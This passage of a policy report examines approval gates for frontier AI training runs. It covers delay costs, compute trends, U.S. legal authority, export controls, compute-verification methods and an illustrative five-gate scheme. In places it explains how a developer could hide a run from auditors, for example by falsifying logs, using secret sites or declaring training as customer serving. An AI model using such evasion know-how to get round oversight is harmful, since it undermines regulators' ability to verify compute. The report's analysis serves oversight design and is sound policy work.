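| From a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it | 3.9 years (median) | Epoch AI |
| Doubling of chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| A large training run | Up to about 90 days | Comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* |
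| Doubling of the compute in the largest runs | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Halving of the compute needed for a given capability | About 3.6 months, but possibly 2 to 12 | Epoch AI |

The 90-day figure is old because it comes from Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 model. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year, which would put the longest runs at six or seven months by now, but the newest data centres could finish a run of a given size in a few weeks. Ninety days is still a reasonable length for an example.

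Changes in hardware are a smaller problem for a run gate than changes in methods. Nvidia announced new generations of its main AI chip in 2020, 2022 and 2024. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to the latest generation. A review lasting a few weeks will usually fall within one generation, and the developer will have already chosen its chips by the time of the review. DOE had more trouble with Aurora because it had to choose the hardware years before delivery.

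Methods change much faster than hardware. Epoch's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch's guess is higher partly because Epoch tries to include the training that follows pretraining.

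All of these numbers are shaky, because developers rarely publish their compute and models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, which makes long comparisons difficult. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, although the two designs aren't very different. Epoch thinks better training data explains much of the progress. A few methods also seem to help large models more than small ones. In one set of experiments, the advantage of a modern design over an older one grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose 30-fold. A new method that gives a modest gain in a developer's small test runs could therefore give a much larger one at full size, and a reviewer could easily miss that.

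If the tenfold guess is right, methods improve by a factor of about 1.5 during a 60-day review. The largest runs, which grow fivefold a year, get 30 percent bigger in that time. Compute at the frontier, adjusted for better methods, would nearly double before the reviewers finished.

Revising the rules takes longer than applying them. DOE took about sixteen months to turn the Secretary's March 2025 memorandum into a new order. GAO reported that the revision was on hold in March 2026, at first partly because a senior official on the board that manages such changes had left. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they would grow eight- or ninefold in sixteen months.

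The price of using a finished model is separate from the cost of training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold. These figures are easy to confuse with Epoch's guess for training because they are close to it. But a company can lower the price of using a model by distilling it or cutting its own profit margin, and neither makes the next frontier training run cheaper. The cost of the largest runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

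### What a delay costs

A cluster loses value every day, whether or not anyone is using it. A simple estimate spreads its purchase price evenly over its useful life:

capital cost of delay = cluster cost × (delay ÷ useful life) × share left idle

Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A cluster that costs that much and lasts five years loses about $5.5 million of its value a day. A gate that leaves it completely idle for 60 days wastes about $330 million.

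A five-year life may be too long an assumption for chips used in frontier training. Epoch AI studied the five main chip designs that developers had stopped using for this purpose, starting with Nvidia's V100. The time from a chip's release to its last frontier model ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years, with a median of 3.9. A cluster bought a year after the chip's release would have even less time for frontier training. But older chips can still serve customers, so a longer life makes sense for a company that both trains models and serves them.

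| Share left idle for 60 days | Cost with a 5-year life | Cost with a 3.9-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $330 million | $420 million |
| 50% | $160 million | $210 million |
| 20% | $66 million | $84 million |
| 5% | $16 million | $21 million |

The idle share makes more difference than the lifetime. While a developer waits for approval, its chips can answer customers' questions, generate training data or run experiments for the next model. The final run of a released model usually takes only a minority of a company's research computing. But a delay can still cause a loss when the chips are busy, because the developer presumably planned the run as the best use of them. If the substitute work is worth 80 percent as much as the run, the effective idle share is 20 percent, even with every chip running. A company can line up other work if it knows the date of a review, but it may have little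 ready if it is suddenly ordered to stop.

Spreading the cost evenly probably understates the loss on a new cluster, because a cluster is most valuable in its first months. If the cluster's value fell in line with the 49 percent annual improvement in chip performance per dollar, it would lose about $630 million in its first 60 days. A company renting 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour would pay $288 million for them to sit idle over the same period.

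Part of the loss comes back, because a later run can use better methods. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* used the same trade-off to calculate how long a run should last. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting early gives it more computing time, but locks in older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years produces useful computation in proportion to

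L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch's later update assumed that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. With methods improving tenfold a year, it would be only 4.6 months.

A developer that waits 60 days for approval could therefore start with methods about 1.5 times as efficient, but only if the regulator lets it change its plan after applying.

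The formula also leaves out losses to competitors, which may exceed the cost of the chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A 60-day delay could use up a sixth or more of a company's lead over such models. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest at the start, by 66 percent a quarter, so a developer that arrives two months after a rival may have to sell at about half the rival's opening price. These losses partly cancel out if every rival has to pass the same gate, but foreign competitors may not have to.

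Reviews also take up staff time. Kothe roughly guessed that unneeded process used up 10 percent of the exascale project's money. The same share of a $2.5 billion training run would be $250 million. Customers also lose if a useful model arrives later. The National Research Council's *Project Cycle Time Reduction* criticised DOE for never calculating the value of finishing a project a month or a year earlier. Without that number, nobody can judge whether a faster review is worth paying for.

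### When a gate is worth the delay

A gate is worthwhile if

chance of finding a reason to stop × harm avoided > cost of delay + expected cost of wrongful refusal

The chance on the left should count only problems that neither the developer nor a later test would have caught in time. The harm is the expected harm if the run went ahead despite the problem. A wrongful refusal means blocking a run that would have been harmless, and the expected loss from it is the chance of that mistake times the value of the lost model.

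Nobody has good figures for most of these inputs, so the table uses invented ones to show which inputs matter. The table assumes that the $10 billion cluster lasts five years and that each day of delay loses $5 million in market position. It also assumes that losing a harmless model costs $5 billion and, unless a different rate is given, that the regulator wrongly refuses 2 percent of runs. The last two columns show how likely the review must be to find a reason to stop in order to break even.

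| Review | Idle chips | Lost position | Wrongful refusal | Total | If harm is $10 billion | If harm is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 100% idle | $330m | $300m | $100m | $730m | 7.3% | 0.73% |
| 60 days, 20% idle | $66m | $300m | $100m | $466m | 4.7% | 0.47% |
| 14 days, 20% idle | $15m | $70m | $100m | $185m | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 14 days, 20% idle, 10% wrongly refused | $15m | $70m | $500m | $585m | 5.9% | 0.59% |

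The chips add little to the cost of a review once the developer finds other work for them. Hurrying the review also raises the total cost if it makes the regulator less accurate. In this example, a careless two-week review costs more than a careful one that takes two months.

We can use the same numbers to decide how long a review should last. With 20 percent of the cluster idle, extending it from 14 days to 60 costs about $280 million. To justify that cost when the potential harm is $10 billion, the extra 46 days must raise the chance of finding a reason to stop by at least 2.8 percentage points. For a $100 billion harm, 0.28 points would be enough. Even people who think AI could cause a far larger catastrophe, and who might therefore accept any delay, should want reviewers to move on to another run when more time on this one would teach them nothing.

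If 20 runs a year went through the 60-day review with 20 percent of the chips idle, the review would cost the industry about $9 billion a year. To justify that cost, the gate would have to prevent a $10 billion disaster nearly every year, or a $100 billion disaster about once a decade. The actual cost would probably be lower, since many of those runs would use smaller clusters.

A long review before the run is hard to justify under this test because capability forecasts are so weak. A short check of the security plan is easier to justify, since the developer can often fix the faults it reveals and still go ahead with the run.

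The developer can't be left to make this calculation alone, because it bears most of the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

### Ways to shorten a review

Some DOE staff and contractors complained early on that the gates greatly slowed their projects. The National Research Council knew of no valid data to support this, since no project had yet completed the process in DOE's 2000 order. It found that a review could cause delay if the documents were poor and needed more work, if the project failed the review because DOE didn't need it enough, or if the team prepared so late that other work had to wait. Good planning can avoid most of the delay from poor documents and late preparation. The council also saw teams polishing slides and rehearsing for reviews. It accepted that this might help people communicate, but it took time and made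 the process seem cumbersome.

Reviewing while work continues is the most promising way to save time. Planning a run takes months, and building a data centre takes about two years, so reviewers could check the security and monitoring plans long before the chips were ready. A final check of any later changes would be much shorter than a full review. Reviewers could also test a saved checkpoint while training continued.

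This gives up some of the protection. If the tests took 14 days, a 90-day run would complete about a sixth of its training before anyone knew the results. DOE accepts a similar risk when it buys long-lead items under CD-3A, but it risks buying the wrong equipment rather than letting a model become dangerous. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping newer checkpoints away from its staff and other systems until the results came back. If the model might cross a serious threshold during the tests, training should pause until they are finished.

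Fixed deadlines make delays predictable, which lets a developer schedule other work for its chips. It is harder to decide what should happen if the regulator misses one. Automatic approval could let dangerous runs through when the regulator was short of staff, and DOE's Office of Project Management lost about 60 percent of its staff in a single year. Automatic refusal would make the deadline almost worthless to the developer. When a project that requested construction money early misses its deadline for CD-2, DOE sends the project's next request to the Deputy Secretary. A late AI review could likewise go to a more senior official, who would have a few days to decide.

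The review period should start only when the application is complete, or developers could use it up by sending documents late. Even then, a deadline leaves less time to follow up a surprising result, so the regulator would need a limited power to extend it and a duty to explain each extension. It would also need decision-makers who could meet at short notice. DOE's calendar is slow, but it allows special meetings of its advisory board and has a streamlined "paper" process for some low-risk decisions.

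**Approving a range of designs** would let a developer adopt better methods without applying again. DOE can already approve a portfolio of related projects with one Critical Decision. The National Research Council complained that project teams usually offered a single plan, so an official who disliked it had to send everything back. It wanted teams to include alternatives and features they might add later. A developer could similarly apply for a run of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, list the kinds of training it might use, and include a smaller version in case the regulator refused the full one.

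The regulator would then know less about the model it was approving. The permitted compute would also produce a more capable model as methods improved. If Epoch's best guess is right, 10²⁷ FLOP used six months after approval would train as capable a model as about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have at approval, though Epoch's range runs from 1.4 to 7 × 10²⁷. These estimates are too uncertain for the regulator to correct for the change reliably, but it could let the approval expire after a few months and require a new review if tests showed an unexpected jump in ability.

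**Standing approval for proven developers** would save the most time, since a company with a good record could start new runs without waiting. DOE has a similar exemption for successful program offices, but it requires a 90 percent success rate over three years. A frontier developer might do only three to six major runs in that time, too few to measure such a rate reliably. Past success is also a weaker guide for AI than for construction, because a more capable model may be harmful even if the developer's last ten were not, while a laboratory that has built ten office buildings on budget can probably build another.

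The National Research Council thought senior managers should delegate decisions only when confident that their subordinates would make the same ones. It thought contractors should never decide which projects to fund. An AI company has an even stronger reason than a contractor to favour its own run, so a standing approval should cover only runs within tested limits of compute and ability. Such an approval would still give established companies an advantage, because new ones would have to wait while their rivals trained.

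DOE's procedure for withdrawing the exemption would be far too slow for AI. An office that loses its exemption has six months to start following the full order, and projects that reach a Critical Decision in that time don't have to comply for that decision. A developer could start and finish a 90-day training run in the same period. An AI regulator would have to be able to suspend a standing approval immediately, including for a run in progress.

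## Private ownership and what could replace the power to withhold funds

A DOE refusal is largely self-enforcing, because a contractor that continued without approval would be spending its own money to build on land it didn't own, and it couldn't keep what it built. An AI company that a regulator turned down would still have its chips, staff and money, and could start the training run the same day.

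### Where DOE's own gates stop

DOE accepts this limit in its own order. When the department uses a building that someone else pays for, for example through a lease, it calls the arrangement alternative financing. The order still requires CD-0 and CD-1, so that officials examine the need and compare the private option with the others. If they choose private financing, "further compliance with this Order will not be required". Nobody then has to approve a baseline or the start of construction, although other laws and policies apply. Energy savings contracts, in which a contractor pays for efficiency improvements and recovers the cost from lower bills, fall outside the order altogether.

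DOE keeps the two gates that cover its own decision to take on the asset and drops those that would have controlled how another party spends its own money. A private training run is even further from DOE's control, because the government isn't the customer and has no decision of its own to make at CD-1.

The timing of the spending also differs. The X-ray source in the earlier example had used about $150 million of its $1.2 billion by CD-3, so a refusal at that gate would have saved almost 90 percent of the money. An AI company pays for its cluster, or commits to renting it, before any single training run and then uses it for many runs.

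The 90-day run on 100,000 chips would cost $430 million at rental prices. If the company owns the chips or has a long lease, a refusal saves little except electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $21 million, or 5 percent of the total. The rest of the money is already committed, so the company will look for the next best use of its chips, which may be another run just below the threshold.

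### What could take the place of the budget

A government has several other ways to put pressure on a developer, and investors and directors have some of their own.

| Substitute | Who holds the power | What they can observe | What they could stop | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence required by law | An agency that Congress chooses | Reports from developers, and inspections | Any run under US jurisdiction | Congress hasn't created one |
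| Conditions on cloud providers | A regulator, acting through the providers | Number of chips and hours, but not the content of the work | Runs on rented chips | Some developers own their data centres |
| Chip export licences | Commerce Department | Sales, shipments and declared uses | Runs abroad | No hold over chips already in the United States |
| Public contracts | The president and federal agencies | Whatever the contract allows | Sales to the government | Developers have other customers |
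| Federal land and power | DOE and other agencies with sites | Construction and total electricity use | New data centres on those sites | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Staged investment | Investors and company boards | Accounts for investors, nearly everything for directors | The next purchase of chips | They profit if the model succeeds |

Only a licence could forbid a run outright, and it would need penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company. The minimum fine in S. 2938, $1 million a day, would add less than 4 percent to the cost of a $2.5 billion run. A better penalty would take away the expected gain by barring the company from using or selling a model it had trained without approval and making it delete the weights. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission similarly made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had built from users' pictures. But a deletion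 order can't recover weights that someone has already stolen or published.

Liability could also lead a company to refuse approval for its own training run. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, propose that developers of the most general, capable and autonomous systems pay for any harm those systems cause, even without proof of negligence. Executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid liability without proof of negligence if an agency or accredited auditor had approved its safety case. Liability deters less once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay, and preventing the largest harms is the main reason for having a gate.

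Cloud providers are better placed than a regulator to stop some runs quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and their providers already measure that use for billing. A law could forbid providers to give any customer more than a certain number of chips without proof of approval. This wouldn't work for companies such as xAI and Google, which run their own data centres, and Anthropic plans to build some too. The large providers also sell AI models themselves and have invested in their customers, so they shouldn't decide which competitors may train, though they could supply a regulator with good records.

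Export licences come closest to withholding money, because they can stop a company from getting the chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to some remote use of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, and it also covers chips switched to this use after the sale. Existing data centres that want to keep serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

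The rule sets its limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 30 percent of their peak speed, they would take 14 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commerce Department restricts who gets American computing power, whatever they do with it, and the rule doesn't apply to an American company's cluster in Memphis. Congress would probably have to authorise a domestic version, such as Belfield's plan to limit the chips of companies that refuse oversight. A domestic version would affect a company's next cluster more than its current one.

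The government has tried cutting off a developer's public contracts, although over a different dispute. In February 2026, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't drop contract terms against their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic still had two new models in use by June and kept spending heavily on computing. Losing the federal government as a customer didn't stop its development work, so a threat to cancel contracts is unlikely to stop a training run.

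Federal land gives DOE a little more control, because a landlord can put conditions in a lease. In July 2025 the department picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, for private AI data centres. It could require tenants there to get approval for large runs and let inspectors in. But if only federal leases carried these conditions, developers might build on private land instead and either generate their own electricity or buy it from a utility, which state regulators oversee in most places.

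Investors already release money in stages for their own reasons. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI in two instalments, and it could reduce the second if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. An investor could attach a safety condition in the same way, but it would have to be willing to lose the deal, since a developer with other willing investors could take their money instead.

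Directors can see much more than investors and can refuse to pay for the next cluster, but their power is less secure than their formal authority suggests. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

A licence backed by reports from cloud providers seems the best replacement for DOE's power to withhold funds. The licence would let a regulator refuse a training run, and the providers' records would show whether the developer had complied. Chip controls, public contracts and leases could support the licence, but a large developer would have an obvious way around each of them.

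### Checking how much a developer computes

DOE can see where its money goes because contractors have to account for it. An AI regulator would have to track chips instead. The first step is a register of who owns the advanced chips and where they are. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique identity, tracking its changes of ownership and auditing a random selection. If the register is incomplete, a company could use chips the regulator doesn't know about.

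The operator would then report how many chips it used and for how long. Inspectors could convert these figures into FLOP with the formula given earlier and compare the result with electricity use. A 100,000-chip run would draw about 140 megawatts under the assumptions above. The operator could not hide that load from the power company, but electricity use alone would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

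Belfield describes a method for checking a large site without inspecting every chip. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a random selection of chips and expects an answer by a deadline. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use and sees nothing of its work. If an undeclared run occupies a fraction *f* of the chips and the auditor tests *n* of them, the chance of testing at least one of those chips is

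1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

In a data centre with 1.5 million chips, a hidden run on 100,000 would use 6.7 percent of the chips. The auditor would need to test 45 chips for a 95 percent chance of including one from the run. Finding a run on 1,000 chips with the same confidence would take about 4,500 tests, but a run that small is far less worrying.

The calculation understates how hard the job is. The puzzles can expose a busy chip that should have been idle, but a company tries to keep all its chips busy. Someone who wanted to hide a training run would declare that the chips were serving customers. The auditor would then have to tell training from serving, perhaps by examining network traffic, since chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, while those serving customers can work in smaller groups.

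The developer could also prove what a declared run had done by keeping a log of its training data and a fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights. An inspector could restart from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two wouldn't match exactly, because large clusters don't always perform operations in the same order, so the inspector would have to allow small differences. The developer would also have to trust the inspector with its weights and data.

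The most ambitious idea is to build the gate into the chips. Under the plan in Keep the Future Human, any closely connected cluster able to perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The permission would work much like a budget, because the cluster would stop when it ran out. The plan would also give whoever controlled the governor, or broke into it, the power to switch off a large part of the computing industry.

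The plan would meet many of its requirements on existing chips through software updates, but a robust version needs new hardware. Even if manufacturers started selling suitable chips now, older ones could remain in frontier use for several years.

A regulator could start checking now with purchase records, cloud bills, the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, electricity meters and site visits. The H100 chip can also prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and running approved software, although this doesn't reveal how much training it has done. These tools are probably good enough to check an honest company's figures. They would be much less reliable against a company that falsified its logs or used a secret site, and the regulator might then depend on employees to report the deception.

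Measuring compute has drawbacks too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unclear definitions to stay below a threshold, which would lead regulators to audit their training practices in detail. They fear that this would take up a lot of staff time on both sides without making anyone safer. That is a good reason to require exact totals only from companies near the limit. Belfield concedes that his plans would make much less sense if developers learned to spread training across distant sites or found much more efficient methods.

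### Legal limits in the United States

DOE needs no special authority to decline to build its own accelerator, but a regulator would need statutory authority to stop a private training run. Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide that authority. Mark and Scher think new legislation is necessary because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance.

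The government's best argument for acting under existing law is national security. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. The department had already used such letters to block chip sales to China. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

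Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's legal grounds as a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a section of the export regulations. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found three weaknesses in the case: the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, the regulations contain an exception for software that is already widely available, and it wasn't clear what Anthropic had exported.

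Opponents might not win in court, however, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that some lawyers expected the Pentagon's supply chain label to fail immediately, but it was still in force three months later.

Export law would be harder to apply to a training run, since a company that trains a model in Tennessee and keeps it there hasn't sent anything abroad. The June letter does suggest one way to do it. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the two models. A similar letter about an unfinished model could leave a developer without many of the people running the training. That would be a clumsy way to stop a run, because it would depend on the nationality of the staff rather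 than the danger of the model.

**Free speech** is the most disputed constitutional question. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that choosing training data, setting a model's aims and designing its guardrails are editorial decisions, much like those the Supreme Court protected for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice*. He also relies on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. If he is right, a regulator that rejected a run because of its training data would be acting much like one that rejected a book because of its contents.

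Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a developer's algorithms but not the model's weights. They draw on a 1990s case in which the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's demand for a licence to export his encryption software. A district court treated his software as speech. Mark and Scher read the appeal decision as distinguishing code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the question is still open.

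Even if training is protected speech, they expect courts to accept a licensing system with proper procedures. They think a law that classified AI research as secret would face much more trouble, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In their view, reviewing compute, security and monitoring plans at a run gate would be fairly safe legally. Reviewing training data or reinforcement learning tasks would be riskier, although those are among the things a safety reviewer would most like to see.

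Disclosure duties have a better chance of surviving in court than a veto. xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, raising First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendment claims (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*). A federal judge decided in March 2026 that the law probably doesn't violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026)). He refused to suspend it, and California has since asked an appeals court to uphold his decision (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The law requires only a high-level summary, so a victory for California wouldn't settle whether a regulator could demand the data itself.

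A developer that was refused approval might also claim that the government had taken its property without compensation, especially if a long ban ruined a business that had borrowed to buy its cluster. But the developer would keep the chips and could use them for other work. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a delay of a few weeks would be hard to challenge as one.

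The developer would have a stronger claim if the regulator leaked its training methods. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the court accepted that trade secrets are property. But it also held that a company has no claim over the disclosure of its data if it knew the government might disclose it and still handed it over in return for permission to sell a product. Congress would therefore need to set the confidentiality rules before developers submitted anything.

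**Due process** affects how a regulator can refuse a training run more than whether it can refuse one. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk small, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Permit holders usually have stronger rights than applicants, so stopping a run halfway could be harder than refusing it at the start. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving only the next compute tranche, which would leave the developer with no right to the rest.

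Anthropic had little of this protection in June. The government didn't publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and R Street complained that there were no published criteria. A senior official told Lawrence that the company's response to the security concerns had damaged the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). In a real emergency, officials may have to act before they hold a hearing, but they still need to tell the company afterwards what it must fix.

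The restrictions lasted eighteen days. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department first let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. When the department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. It was still unclear what Anthropic had changed, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), so the next developer couldn't learn from the case how to get approval.

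Mark and Scher see slow rulemaking as the largest legal obstacle to an approval system. DOE can change its order without consulting the public because the order governs the department's own projects, but the last revision still took about sixteen months. An agency that regulates private companies normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the final rule in court. Congress could put the basic duties in the statute and let the agency adjust thresholds by a quicker procedure.

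### When a refused run moves abroad

DOE rarely has to worry that someone else will build what it has turned down. After Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, the European laboratory CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. The United States lost prestige and some scientific leadership, but the European machine did it no harm. But a dangerous AI model trained in another country could do Americans as much damage as one trained at home.

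A refusal prevents less harm if a foreign developer might soon do an equally dangerous run. In the earlier example, a 14-day review that cost $185 million was justified if it had at least a 1.9 percent chance of finding a reason to stop a $10 billion disaster. If there were a 60 percent chance that a foreign developer would soon cause the same harm, a refusal would prevent only $4 billion of expected harm, and the review would need a 4.6 percent chance. This calculation leaves out the time a refusal could still give the regulator to prepare defences.

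Foreign competition is a weaker objection to a gate's other functions, such as enforcing security. If reviewers make a company protect its model weights properly, the benefit remains even if a foreign competitor trains its own model. Better security would also help the United States keep its lead, since stealing the finished model is the cheapest way for a rival to catch up.

Within three days of the June restrictions, cybersecurity executives were urging the government to lift them, arguing that they could help America's adversaries more than they protected the country, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the restrictions were difficult to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Both complaints concerned models that defenders were already using.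 Delaying a model that nobody has yet would take nothing away from defenders, though they might get their next improvement later.

The United States can make it harder to move a training run abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented its November rule as a way to close the gap between buying American chips and using them remotely in a third country (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the seller reports the sale. An American developer could therefore still build a cluster in Malaysia. A domestic gate on training runs would have to apply to a company wherever it trained, or the company could avoid the gate by moving the work.

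Other countries would have to cooperate for a refusal to hold everywhere. Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules, and an agreement to sell the best chips only to countries that pass. He thinks this could be easier than controlling nuclear material, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But a country that learns to make its own chips no longer needs to buy them under the agreement. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

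Aguirre's plan would start with an American pause on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the government could lift if other countries refused to follow. That option would limit the disadvantage of going first, but it would also give a rival that expected the pause to fail a reason to keep training until the government lifted it.

### A public or joint project

A government could avoid many of these problems by paying for frontier training itself. It would own the cluster and the model, and could stop a run by declining to fund it. It wouldn't need a licensing law for its own project, and a company would struggle to claim a free speech right to train on the government's machines.

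Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partners would agree on a pilot project, carry it out and increase their investment gradually, depending on the results. They would later bring in the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. The Critical Decisions would fit the early stages well. At CD-0, the partners would establish why they needed a frontier model. At CD-1, they would compare a new cluster with rented computing, and CD-2 and CD-3 would control the large commitments. The partners would still need separate gates for training runs once the data centre was operating.

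DOE has some relevant experience. It put the Exascale Computing Project's research through the gates by treating it as construction, and it could treat model development the same way. It also kept control over who uses Lux, a machine that AMD helped pay for.

A leading training run could require several times as much investment as everything DOE is now building, and the department would take it on with a depleted Office of Project Management. Belfield estimated in 2024 that such a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, with total investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The figures Murray and Kaptur gave for projects at risk imply that DOE's entire project portfolio is worth about $45 billion.

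A public project would also put the builder and the reviewer in the same government. DOE's project managers have a history of acting as advocates for their projects, and the pressure to do so would be greater if leaders believed they were racing China. Officials could excuse a dangerous run as a national necessity, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to object. Belfield thinks including allies would make the project more legitimate and less threatening to other countries. Allies who helped fund it could at least withhold their money, which could stop the project if the largest contributor couldn't continue without them.

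Private companies would keep training frontier models unless they joined the public project or a law stopped them. If the government built its own cluster without restricting the companies, it would control its own training runs but gain no new control over theirs. A public project meant to replace private runs would therefore require the licensing power its supporters had hoped to avoid, and Congress would have to approve both the funding and the ban on private runs.

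## A staged authorisation worked through for one training run

The illustrative scheme in this section adapts the five Critical Decisions to one training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that Congress has created an agency with the power to license such runs. The agency, its deadlines and all the test scores are fictional.

The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would need about 390 days for a run this large, well past the nine months after which a run stops making economic sense. The example therefore uses the $10 billion cluster, with an assumed capacity of 430,000 H100 chips, just under a third of Colossus 2's. At 30 percent of peak speed, the cluster performs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day and finishes the run in 90 days. The computing is worth about $1.9 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining uses the first 80 percent of the compute, and reinforcement learning uses the rest.

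*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets out the nearest published scheme, for a government-run project. The project's technical teams would present a safety case to a board before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use, and whenever the model was about to get access to more systems, data or computing. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. But the scheme has no checkpoint during pretraining, which uses most of the compute.

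### Five gates and eight decisions

| Gate | Developer submits | Reviewer | Deadline | Agency decides | Approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Purpose | Purpose, size and foreseeable hazards | Agency staff | 10 days | Which hazards the developer must address | Reserved dates for later reviews |
| 1. Approach | Training methods, alternatives and security plan | Outside security and training experts | 25 days | Whether the plan protects the weights and contains the model | The right to submit a forecast |
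| 2. Forecast | Predicted scores on five hazard tests, with ranges, and a safety case | A separate forecasting team | 25 days | Whether the ranges are credible and the safeguards cover them | A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 3. Training: start | Proof that the safeguards are working | Inspectors | 5 days | Whether to start | 1 percent of the compute |
| 3. Training: at 1 percent | Checkpoint and logs | Inspectors | 5 days | Whether the controls work | Up to 10 percent |
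| 3. Training: at 10 percent | Checkpoint and test results | Outside evaluators | 10 days | Whether the forecast still holds | Up to 100 percent |
| 4. Use: internal | Finished model and updated safety case | Outside evaluators | 10 days | Which internal uses are safe | Those uses only |
| 4. Use: release | Records of internal use and release safeguards | Evaluators and government specialists | 20 days | Whether outsiders may use the model | Release |

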